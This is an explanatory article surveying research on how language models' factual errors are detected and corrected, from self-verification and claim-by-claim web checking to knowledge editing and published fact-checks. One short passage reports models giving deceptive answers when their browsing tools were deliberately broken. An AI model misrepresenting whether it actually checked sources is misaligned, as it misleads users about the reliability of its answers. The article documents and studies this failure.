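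The training examples came from trivia questions, and many included false answers so that the model could learn what to do after a mistake. Ordinary training would teach the model to repeat those falsehoods as well as to check them. VeriFY therefore leaves the false passages in the examples for the model to read, but does not train it to produce them.

Altinisik and colleagues report that VeriFY cut hallucination rates by 9.7% to 53.3% and reduced recall by 0.4% to 5.7%. Recall here means the share of questions the model can answer correctly that it still answers after training, not the share of errors it catches.

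Those ranges are hard to match with the detailed results. On the trivia test, one version of the method cut false answers by a third to three-quarters, depending on the model, but recall fell to between 85% and 94%, a loss of at least 6%. The trade-off also varied a lot between models. After training, Gemma-2-9B gave 12 fewer false answers per 100 questions and about 2 fewer right ones, which is an excellent trade-off. Llama-3.1-8B gave 5 fewer false answers and 4 fewer right ones, which many users would not want.

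The models were small, with 2 to 12 billion weights, and the improvement was less impressive on unfamiliar questions. After training, about 45% of Gemma-2-9B's answers to HotpotQA questions were still false, compared with 56% before. Like other consistency checks, VeriFY has trouble with errors that a model repeats every time. The training adds to this problem because Altinisik and colleagues discarded every example in which the first answer was wrong but the second was consistent with it, so the model was never trained on persistent errors.

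One experiment suggests that the training relies on signals specific to each model. Models trained on examples from a different model family hardly learned to abstain. Gemma-2-9B declined only 1.5% of questions after training on examples from Qwen2.5-7B, compared with about 15% after training on its own.

### What happens when the check repeats

One response to a weak check is to repeat it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, studied this with eight open models of 3 to 120 billion weights, on math, science and common-sense questions. In their method, the model writes its reasoning as separate steps, then judges whether the result is right. If it decides something is wrong, it looks for the first faulty step, goes back to the step before it and continues from there. It repeats this process until it accepts the answer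 or reaches a limit.

Models could find the faulty step, especially the larger ones. A new attempt was 2.7 times as likely to succeed when the model went back far enough to remove the first mistake. The method produced gains of 15% to 31% when the models had an answer key to identify which results were wrong.

Without the answer key, the models judged their own answers with 70% to 87% accuracy, depending on the round. From one round to the next, they flagged more of the wrong answers but recognized fewer of the right ones, so the right answers still in the loop were increasingly likely to be rejected. This change must be partly due to selection. Answers that a model accepts leave the loop, so the later rounds contain mostly questions on which the model has already rejected an answer.

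Overall, the procedure fixed 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and broke 3.9% of those that were right. Whether this improves accuracy depends on how many answers were right to begin with, although Samanta and colleagues count it as a success because the first figure is larger. At these rates, a model that starts with half its answers right would gain about 3.5 points, one that starts at about 73% would gain nothing, and one that starts at 80% would lose about a point.

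Samanta and colleagues also tried a check based on Chain-of-Verification, in which the model answered its checking questions without seeing its solution. This raised the share of wrong answers it caught from 55% to 59% without wrongly flagging more correct ones. Hiding the draft thus helps with reasoning too, but only slightly.

### Models that check themselves as they reason

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. While reasoning, the model often rechecks a step and tries another, so it has had a chance to correct itself before anyone asks it to revise its answer.

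Language models can now sometimes correct their own reasoning. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked newer models to revise their answers without outside help. Pooled across the models, the revisions improved the score on every benchmark, though by very different amounts. The last two columns of the table show changed answers as a share of all questions.

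| Model and test | First answer | Revised | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, logic puzzles | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert questions | 11.0% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert questions | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

The logic puzzles ask for a set of true and false values that satisfies a formula. Checking a set only takes substitution, so a model can recognize its right answers and leave them alone. The expert questions are multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned more than three-quarters of its right answers to them. Its score still rose because 89% of its original answers were wrong, so almost any change was more likely to help than to hurt. Gemini 2.5 Pro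 broke 27% of its right answers and fixed 16% of its wrong ones. Revising at those rates would have lowered its score if it had started above about 37%.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, asked models and people to answer questions, then to review their own answers and keep or change them. On multiple-choice math, the people improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average. GPT-4o fell from 80.1% to 78.7%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose slightly, from 94.8% to 95.3%. For most of the models, revising was statistically no better than answering the question afresh. Further tests of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern. Neither the people nor the models received extra information, so the people's gains show that the task left room for improvement.

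These experiments test revision after the model has finished, but models do correct mistakes while they are still reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' math reasoning and let the models continue. Many open models corrected the errors, including some without special training in long reasoning. According to *FoE* (2026), 67.1% of the corrections that reasoning models made within their first solution to a problem were genuine, while 32.4% were fake. In further solutions to the same problem, genuine corrections were no longer the most common kind.

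Checking a finished answer accomplishes much less. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined what two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, did after they reached an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five failed answers, all by fixing the format, while QwQ corrected none and made three correct answers wrong. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that training a model on more examples of reflection improved its first answers but made it no more likely to correct a wrong one, even when the examples showed successful corrections.

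### Does reasoning correct facts?

Reasoning can help a model find a fact that it has stored but can't produce immediately. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models with reasoning switched on and off. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, but with it on, the model listed the kings in order and reached the right one. Some of the benefit didn't depend on what the model wrote. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think" repeated many times, its accuracy on short factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning.

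Reasoning rarely produces a fact that isn't in the model's weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that thinking recovers 40% to 65% of facts that a model has encoded but can't recall directly, but only 5% to 15% of those it hasn't encoded. Current models may not fully use even the facts they have stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, to think step by step raised its scores on two sets of factual questions by about one point. The same instruction did not help reasoning models with math, presumably because their training had already taught them to reason well about it.

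The effect of reasoning for longer is separate from the effect of reasoning at all. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions, which they answered from memory with varying amounts of reasoning. Most didn't become consistently more accurate as they reasoned for longer, and several gave more false answers. On SimpleQA, false answers from GPT-5 mini rose by more than 15 points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens.

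Most of the change came from the models becoming more or less willing to answer. When GPT-OSS-20B thought longer, 95% of its new false answers were to questions it had previously declined. Grok-3 mini gave fewer false answers when it thought longer, but in 93% of those cases it abstained instead of finding the right answer. These results give little reason to expect a model to correct its facts by thinking longer.

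Models sometimes become more confident in a wrong guess as they reason. When GPT-OSS-20B was asked when a researcher had received an honor, it abstained if given little time to think. Given more time, it began with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended up "fairly sure" of the same wrong year. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that models reflected about 2.12 times as often in reasoning that contained hallucinations as in a comparison group. Difficult questions could cause both the errors and the reflection, so the figure doesn't prove that reflection caused the hallucinations. It does mean that a model can visibly doubt itself without correcting anything.

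A right answer can also rest on false reasoning. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that rewarding models only for the final result during training led them to make more false statements in their reasoning, sometimes even when the final answer was correct. Users who read the reasoning as an explanation would then absorb errors that don't show up in a test of final answers.

False statements in the reasoning also make the final answer less reliable. Gekhman and colleagues checked the factual claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash made while it reasoned. On one set of questions, 41.4% of its final answers were right when all those claims were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On another set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Question difficulty explains some of the gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

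Keeping only the attempts whose facts were all true would have raised accuracy on the first set modestly, from 27.9% to 31.3%. Another run of Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with access to web search, checked the facts, so the gain would not have come from the model reflecting on its own answers.

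## Does outside evidence or a second model make the check work?

A model that grades its own answers from memory tends to be too generous, and search results can correct much of that. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-3.5 judged its own answers to a set of factual questions. Without search it put its accuracy at 0.81. With search it put it at 0.64, close to the 0.63 that the answers scored against a reference key. The weights were the same both times, so the evidence made the difference. (Two averages can match even if many individual verdicts are wrong, so GPT-3.5 need not have picked out the right answers to reject.)

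### Checking an answer claim by claim

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, described a way of checking text against the web that later systems still build on. It used PaLM, a Google language model, in five steps:

1. PaLM reads a passage and writes questions about everything in it that needs checking. It does this three times, and the system pools the questions.
2. The system runs each question through Google Search, cuts the top five pages into four-sentence snippets, and keeps the most relevant one.
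3. PaLM works out what answer the passage implies and what answer the snippet implies, and judges whether they agree.
4. If they disagree, PaLM changes the passage as little as it can. The system discards very large edits.
5. The system attaches up to five snippets to the finished passage as evidence.

In one case, a passage gave 2016 as the year an Indian pay commission submitted its report. A search found a page dating the report to November 2015, and PaLM changed only the year. Chain-of-Verification also uses questions about a draft, but the model answers them from its own weights.

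The improvement was modest. Human raters found that the evidence fully supported 35.4% of the sentences in PaLM's original answers to factual questions and 43.4% after revision. More than half of the sentences still lacked full support, partly because RARR tends to keep a claim when it finds no evidence about it.

An editor that changes more of the text can score higher on support without being more useful. An older system called EFEC raised support to 48.3%, but it preserved the original meaning of only 16% of the passages, compared with 90% for RARR. It often dropped sentences or reduced the passage to a single sentence. Gao and colleagues point out that an editor could reach 100% support by replacing every passage with a copy of some web page.

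SAFE, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, uses similar steps to grade long answers. It splits an answer into single claims, searches Google for each, and judges whether the results support it. Later researchers found weaknesses in both the searching and the splitting. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), SAFE runs five searches per claim but reads only the short snippets on the results page, which often repeat each other. In one test, misleading snippets led it to mark as supported a claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. A newer checker that ran one search and processed the top five results carefully agreed more closely with human annotators.

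For *VERISCORE* (2024), three annotators compared the claims that SAFE and the paper's own method extracted from 120 passages. They preferred SAFE's claims in only 26 of 360 judgments. Poor extraction matters because searching for evidence can't fix a claim that has lost its context or that the original sentence never made.

### Checking a summary against the patient's record

In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on a task like GPT-4's with Meg's appointment, but using hospital records instead of a single transcript. They had an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, summarize the hospital stays of 100 patients. The same model then split each summary into statements, compared each one with up to 50 facts retrieved from the patient's record, and marked it as supported, not supported or not addressed.

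In one summary, Llama wrote that a patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the intubation was for a procedure. VeriFact marked the statement as not supported after Llama checked it against the relevant notes.

To measure how often VeriFact was right, three clinicians labeled each of 13,290 statements from these summaries and from ones written by doctors. The consensus label was the majority vote, with further review where all three differed. The first round of labeling took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. At that rate, a single clinician would need more than an hour to check a summary with 30 statements, which explains the interest in automating the work.

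Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician's ability, because it agreed with the consensus up to 92.7% of the time while clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time. But the first figure is for whole sentences and the second is for single claims. The comparison also favors VeriFact because two clinicians disagree whenever either makes a mistake, while VeriFact is compared with a consensus that removes most individual mistakes.

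A rough correction is possible. If each clinician matches the consensus with probability q, and they make mistakes independently, two of them agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives the last column of this table, which covers the model-written summaries:

| Unit | Two clinicians agree | VeriFact matches the consensus | One clinician would match the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
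| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% | about 92% |
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% | about 94% |

The formula assumes two possible verdicts, but allowing for three barely changes the result. By this estimate, VeriFact was about as good as one clinician at judging sentences and somewhat worse at judging single claims, which is still impressive for a program that can run on every summary.

The overall figures are also a poor measure of how well anyone finds errors, because most statements in the model-written summaries were supported. When at least one clinician had marked a statement as not supported, clinicians agreed only about a third of the time. Some of that drop is inevitable when looking only at statements that somebody objected to, but the consensus is still least secure on the statements that matter most for finding errors.

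The study's final version appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released a matching dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, with 13,070 statements and verdicts from several more models. A blog post with the article's title, *Verifying Facts in Patient Care Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), gives the best agreement as 93.2%. It reports that moving from a Llama model with 8 billion weights to one with 70 billion improved agreement by 7.1%, and that reasoning before the verdict added another 4.3% to 5.1%.

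Other medical studies found that models can replace some expert review. The review *Artificial Authority* reports that a model's ratings of the quality of clinical summaries agreed strongly with physicians' ratings. The model took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for physicians.

### Searching before the answer

A model can also search before it writes, as ChatGPT does by default. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, o3, on requests for biographies and for detailed accounts of people, places and concepts. To grade the answers, one run of o3 listed the claims in each, and another, with a web browser, marked each claim as true, false or unsure. Whether or not the models could browse while answering, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3.

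Better use of search therefore can't be the whole reason for the improvement. But the ratio compares two models, so it doesn't show how much browsing helped either one. The gap was also much smaller without web access on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, where gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of questions incorrectly and o3 46%. A model writing a biography can leave out whatever it is unsure of, but each SimpleQA question is about one particular fact.

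Some systems search only when the model seems to need it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes one built around Llama 3.1 8B. The model first answers from memory and scores its own claims. If the score is high enough, the user gets that answer. Otherwise the system searches trusted sources on the subject, then the open web, and discards irrelevant pages. The model writes a new answer and checks its claims against the remaining pages. If no search produces enough support, the system returns an apology instead of an answer.

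Another model, Gemma 3 27B, compared the new system's answers with Llama's unaided answers on five sets of questions. It preferred the new system's answers 83.7% of the time on questions about who held a position between two dates, but only 50% of the time on general questions, with many ties. These figures measure a model's preferences, not accuracy. The 83.7% also excludes 64 of those 150 date questions because the system had used up its search allowance.

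The results fit the common-sense expectation that looking things up helps most with obscure or recent facts. The weak point is the first step, because wrong answers that Llama gives with high confidence are never checked by search.

### How checks with evidence still fail

Often the available sources don't show whether a claim is true. VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, who had talked to patients and colleagues and seen notes missing from the research dataset. Even after Chung and colleagues merged "not supported" and "not addressed" into one verdict, VeriFact matched the consensus on only about 79% of these statements. A checker can detect that something is missing from the record, but that doesn't show whether the doctor made it up.

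A search can also fail without the user knowing. When OpenAI deliberately broke the browsing tools, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive answers in 11% of cases and o3 in 61%. OpenAI later reported 23% for GPT-6.2 Astra in a different system card, so the figures may not be comparable, but the problem persists.

Outside evidence can mislead a check if the source is wrong or is about something other than the claim. PaLM correctly wrote that the TV series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. RARR found a page advertising the show on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed the network. VeriFact treats everything in a patient's record as true, so it will approve a misdiagnosis that someone copied from one note to the next.

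The wording of a search affects which sources it finds. Gao and colleagues give the example of a claim that California produces the most peaches. Searching for the sentence itself found a page that supported it, while the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article listing South Carolina. They use this example to recommend neutral questions. The advice is sensible, but California grows far more peaches than South Carolina, so here the neutral question apparently led RARR to replace a true claim with a false one.

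A real source may also not support the sentence that cites it. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes a test of five models on 1,200 medical questions. For the best of them, GPT-4 with web search, the cited sources did not support up to 30% of statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. One answer recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, but its source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which typically use less energy. Search had solved the problem of links to nonexistent pages, so a reader who clicked on the link would have found a real page on the right subject.

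Haque and colleagues report more recent figures for a much smaller model. After filtering and checking, the retrieved documents still did not support 13.6% to 21.2% of claims on most of the question sets, and 33.1% on questions about global statistics. Haque and colleagues attribute the higher figure mainly to small differences in units and dates. The two studies used different questions and methods, so comparing these results with the earlier 30% does not measure progress.

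A model can still reason incorrectly from good sources. RARR, for example, was given a passage saying that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand, so he needs only one hand to count to five. It corrected the number to four but left the conclusion unchanged. This type of error may be common in medicine. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), physicians traced 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, not to missing knowledge. Looking up each fact separately would probably miss many of these errors.

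The question may contain the error. When Haque and colleagues' system was asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, it found reports of Argentina's 2022 victory and confirmed the second win, although Messi had won only one World Cup.

### Trusting a mistaken tool

A model that relies on evidence will also rely on bad evidence. In an earlier study, ClashEval, models replaced their own correct answer with incorrect retrieved content in more than 60% of cases, according to *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026). They did so less often when the error was less plausible.

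Liu and Gao studied the problem in computer security, where a model can check a tool's claims for itself. They gave 11 model configurations from four companies pieces of code with and without a security flaw, along with notes in the style of an automatic code analyzer. Some notes were true, while others described a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing.

False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. The models had the code in both cases, but they were much less likely to look after an assurance.

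This asymmetry is worrying for fact-checking, because a page that appears to confirm a false claim could mislead a model in the same way as a false assurance. The model might examine a confirmation much less carefully than a contradiction. The experiment was about code, so it is uncertain how far this happens with ordinary facts.

Telling the models to treat the notes as unproven claims seemed to help at first, but the effect disappeared when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new code. Having the model check each note in a separate prompt, then showing it which notes had failed, worked better. When the notes gave false assurances, this method raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

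### What a second model adds

Before asking which model to add, it is worth asking what happens when the two disagree. Take the checker from the earlier example, with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 1,000 claims of which 50 are false. Suppose a second checker is equally good and makes its mistakes independently:

| A claim is flagged if | False claims caught | True claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
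| the first checker objects | 40 | 95 |
| either checker objects | 48 | about 181 |
| both checkers object | 32 | about 10 |

Adding a second model can therefore catch more errors or reduce false alarms, but neither rule does both. Requiring both models to object makes sense if a program will rewrite every flagged claim. If a person will review the flags, it is often better to flag a claim when either model objects.

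*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a system that checks news summaries against the original article, Wikipedia and a web search. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, which come from different developers, each rate how strongly the evidence contradicts a claim, from 0 to 1. A third model, Qwen-Plus, rewrites the claim if the average rating is above 0.5. If one model rates a claim 1 and the other rates it 0, the average is exactly 0.5 and the claim stays, so a rewrite requires both models to find at least some contradiction.

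As a result, the system was extremely cautious. Of the 100 summaries in the test, 57 had a planted error. The system left the 43 correct summaries unchanged, but it also left most of the planted errors in place. On a 100-point factuality scale, the score for the faulty summaries rose only from 67 to 69, and the score for the whole set rose from 81 to 82. The system made no edits when Llama replaced Qwen-Plus.

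Xie and Ni emphasize that their system scores 22 points higher than an older one based on RARR, but leaving the summaries unedited scores 21 points higher than that older system. They also report that three human evaluators' average rating for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5 on a sample of 50 summaries. This is hard to explain when so few summaries changed. If one in ten did, those would have had to gain 3.6 points on average, on a scale that only runs from 1 to 5.

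Planted errors should be among the easier ones to find because the checker has the article. The disappointing result shows that more judges and sources don't guarantee a better check, but not that using models from different developers is a bad idea.

Instead of consulting a second model, one can use the same computing to generate more answers from the first, but this exposes only errors that vary between answers. A second model is most useful for catching errors that the first repeats every time. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, Llama3.1-70B seldom shared Qwen2.5-14B's persistent errors, so comparing the two models' answers would have exposed many that asking Qwen again could not.

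In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, choosing the second model from a different family made little difference, and it probably matters even less when the checker has good evidence. VeriFact's Llama could judge its own summaries because it had the patient's record to check them against, though the model's size also made a considerable difference.

In a debate, several models read each other's answers and revise their own. Xie and Ni cite earlier research in which debate improved factual accuracy compared with a single model's response, but a debate uses many responses. When Huang and colleagues compared debate with a simple vote among the same number of separate answers, the vote did better. One likely reason is that a model in a debate can lead the others to abandon a right answer, while separate answers can't influence each other. That experiment used GPT-3.5 on math, so it doesn't settle whether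 debate between current models helps with facts. Anyone proposing a debate should at least show that it beats a vote that uses the same number of answers.

### A checker that no argument can sway

In mathematics, a proof can be checked in a way that doesn't depend on how convincing it sounds or who wrote it. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that reads proofs written in a formal language. Its small core component, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results.

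This makes it safe to let a model guess, because only valid proofs will pass, however many bad ones it produces. The check also doesn't depend on which model wrote the proof or what mistakes that model tends to make. A working kernel won't certify a step that breaks its rules, whereas a code analyzer like the one Liu and Gao imitated can wrongly report that a safety check is present.

Most factual claims, such as a person's birthday, have no such checker because they don't follow from axioms. A program could prove that if the birth register is correct, the birthday is April 1, but someone still has to establish that the register is correct. The same limit applies when a program can compute part of a claim. A calculator could have been used to show that the BMI of 14.8 in Meg's revised note didn't match her height and weight, but not to find out whether anyone had weighed her.

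Even in mathematics, Lean's kernel checks only the formal statement it receives. Suppose a theorem is meant to cover all prime numbers, but its formal version accidentally assumes that the prime is divisible by 4. There are no such primes, so any conclusion follows, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof. Subtraction can also cause errors. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because that number system has no negatives, so a formal statement that uses subtraction may not mean what the mathematician intended. The kernel can't detect either kind of mismatch, so someone who understands both the formal statement and the intended theorem has to compare them.

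## How can human corrections reach a model?

The 2023 proposal for GPT-4 relied on people to catch whatever the second run missed. But correcting a false claim in one answer doesn't change the model, so the next user may get the same claim.

Human corrections can take effect in four ways. A developer can use ratings and flagged errors in post-training, or edit a single fact in the weights. Fact-checkers can publish corrections that a model may find when it searches the web. Someone can also review each answer and fix any errors before anyone uses it, but this doesn't change the model.

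### Ratings and flagged errors

OpenAI used ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue, along with other labeled comparisons, to train GPT-4's reward model. Because the reward model then scored GPT-4's outputs on many other prompts, a correction could affect answers that nobody had flagged.

Feedback from raters works best for errors that follow a pattern. If raters keep marking down chatbots that claim to have a degree, the model can learn to stop inventing a personal history. But correcting one person's birthday doesn't teach the model anyone else's. Developers could train the model on the correct birthdays, but Gekhman and colleagues found that teaching a model new facts this way can make it hallucinate more about other facts.

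OpenAI still collects flagged conversations, at least for testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the model that became ChatGPT's default in May 2026 made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on especially difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. On high-stakes prompts in areas like medicine, law and finance, it made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims.

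These are relative figures. A 37.3% reduction could take the error rate from 40% to 25% or from 4% to 2.5%. The reduction could also come partly from shorter answers, because OpenAI describes the new model as less wordy. A model that makes a third fewer claims at the same accuracy will make a third fewer false ones, and OpenAI doesn't state whether it adjusted for this. It also doesn't attribute the improvement to training on flagged errors, so the result can't show how well that training works.

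A more basic weakness of ratings is that raters often can't tell whether a claim is true. OpenAI's announcement includes a case where they can. A user asks two models to check a faulty solution to √(x + 7) = x − 1. GPT-5.3 Instant concludes that the equation has no real solution, while GPT-5.5 Instant finds the mistake and gives x = (3 + √33)/2, or about 4.37. A rater who knows no algebra can check this answer with a calculator, since √11.37 and 4.37 − 1 are both about 3.37.

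No calculation will help a rater judge the title of a doctoral dissertation. If one answer gives a title and the other is "I don't know", the title looks more helpful unless the rater looks it up. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that raters discover a false title in a quarter of comparisons and then always prefer "I don't know". In the remaining three-quarters they choose the title 80% of the time. The false title then wins

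0.75 × 0.8 = 60%

of all comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it above the honest answer. With these habits, raters would have to discover the error in more than 37.5% of comparisons before "I don't know" came out ahead. It is uncertain how much of the guessing in real models comes from this.

Users who flag errors sometimes know more than hired raters because they ask about their own town or field. But they flag only the errors they notice, and their corrections reach other users only when the developer trains and releases another model.

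### Editing one fact in the weights

Researchers have also tried to change a single association in the weights without retraining the model. The classic method is ROME, or Rank-One Model Editing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers find a layer of the network that matters for recalling facts about a subject. They scramble the activations for the subject's name, then restore them at one place at a time to find out where this brings the right answer back.
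2. In that layer, a matrix of weights W multiplies a list of numbers that stands for the Eiffel Tower, called the key k. The result, Wk, carries information about the tower to later layers.
3. The researchers search for a different result, v, that leads the model to answer "Rome".
4. They change the matrix so that the same key now produces v:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk)

Multiplying both sides by k gives W′k = v, as intended. The researchers choose the list u so that the change hardly affects the keys of other subjects.

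Several methods build on this one. *MEMIT* spreads the edit over a range of early layers, and *AlphaEdit* restricts it to changes that should leave other stored facts unchanged. The experiments usually insert false claims, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, because a model that gives the new answer must have learned it from the edit.

Correcting a fact in a model should also change the answers that depend on it. If a developer edited GPT-4 to stop describing metformin as an injection, the model should also stop advising patients on where to inject it. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses MQuAKE, a benchmark of 3,000 edits, to test whether ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and other editing methods achieve this. After each edit, it measures separately whether the model recalls the new fact, whether it can answer questions that combine that fact with one to three others, and whether its answers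 on unrelated subjects stay the same. For the second measure, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy.

Another benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria. The table applies them to an invented edit, "Ada's brother is Tom".

| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Tom's sister is Ada |
| Compositionality I | The employer of Ada's brother is Tom's employer |
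| Compositionality II | If Ada founded a company, the brother of its founder is Tom |
| Subject aliasing | The answer is still Tom if the question uses Ada's nickname |
| Preservation | Ada's other brothers are still her brothers |
| Relation specificity | Ada's birthplace is the same as before |

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran this test with 100 edits on models that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. A version of MEMIT often failed to insert even the edited fact, because most of the names were several tokens long. The paper's improved method inserted many more. But on facts that both methods had edited successfully, both methods scored only 0.33 on logical generalization for one model and 0.50 for the other, meaning that at least half of the implications failed even though the edit had worked. The comparison covers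 just nine facts for one model and eight for the other, so the true rates could be quite different.

Newer methods adjust related facts together with the edited one. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) tested one on LLaMA3-8B with 200 MQuAKE cases. Its average score was 9.4% higher than the best earlier method's, and the advantage grew from 6.3% on questions combining two facts to 15.8% on those combining four. These percentages are relative, so a 9.4% gain would raise a score of 50 to about 55. The scoring is lenient, since the model only has to assign the new answer a higher probability than the old one and might still reply with something else. The researchers also supplied the other facts that had to change in each chain, which someone would have to work out for a real correction.

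Editing requires access to the weights, so only OpenAI could edit a model like GPT-6 Astra. It could be worthwhile for a few serious, recurring errors. For a fact that will change again next year, it is simpler to put the current version in a document that the model reads.

### Fact-checks that a search can find

Fact-checkers can supply such documents without the developer's help. Full Fact (2026) tested whether this works by questioning models about fake content and false claims before and after it published its own articles on them. It used three versions of Google's Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), OpenAI's ChatGPT 5 and xAI's Grok 4, all through their APIs. Its staff counted 39 major errors over five months.

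One question was about a picture of a broken window in a Ryanair cabin. A passenger really had nearly been sucked out of a window, but Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane* explains that the picture was AI-generated and didn't match real photos of the damage. After Full Fact published the article, every model that had been wrong about the picture got it right. The same happened with a video about the Green Party.

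Two Gemini models were still wrong about AI-generated images of Earth. Another question was about a story, told in videos, that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had said the UK had "lost its moral compass" and that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had banned him from the country. Full Fact found no evidence for the quotation or the ban, and concluded that the voice of the Sky News editor in the clips was almost certainly AI-generated. When asked again after publication, Grok corrected one error about the story and introduced another.

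A model's weights don't change when a charity publishes an article, so if the articles changed the answers, they must have done it through search. That is the most likely explanation for the Ryanair picture and the Green Party video, but the test can't establish it. Other news outlets may have published their own corrections in the meantime. Answers also vary from day to day, as Full Fact's later ten-week test found, so some wrong answers would have become correct without any article. Repeating the test with false claims that nobody had fact-checked would have shown how often this happens.

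OpenAI replied that tests run through its API don't reflect what ChatGPT users experience. This is a reasonable objection to the error count for its own model, because ChatGPT searches the web by default, while programmers using the API have to turn search on.

A larger study separated how much a fact-check helps a model from how hard it is to find. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that the American organization PolitiFact had already checked. The models had to predict PolitiFact's rating on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The best score was 0.90 out of 1 when the models received summaries of PolitiFact's fact-checks, and 0.27 when they didn't. Random guessing would score about 0.17.

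The low score is a little harsh, because a model that answers "False" where PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire" counts as wrong. The high score shows that the models could read a verdict people had already reached, which is an easy task because a summary of a fact-check makes the rating almost obvious. Giving the models web search instead of summaries helped unevenly, even though PolitiFact publishes its fact-checks on the web, so finding the right article seems to be a large part of the problem.

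It may be even harder for a correction to reach a model when the question is about a picture. For *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, Full Fact staff searched with a still from a viral video that supposedly showed asylum seekers arriving in Dover. Google's AI summary placed the crowd on Dover Beach, although Full Fact had already debunked the claim and traced the footage to what appears to be a beach in Goa, India.

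Fact-checks also take time to write. The German broadcaster DW warns that chatbots are more likely to fail on new, fast-spreading false reports and find the fact-checks only later. In the meantime, a search may find only the false reports. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes a study by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, which found that chatbots spread false claims twice as often as a year earlier. Developers had given the chatbots web access and trained them to decline fewer questions, which improved some answers but brought false stories into others.

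More recent tests give a mixed picture:

- For NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), researchers tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 on ten false claims then spreading online. The chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time.
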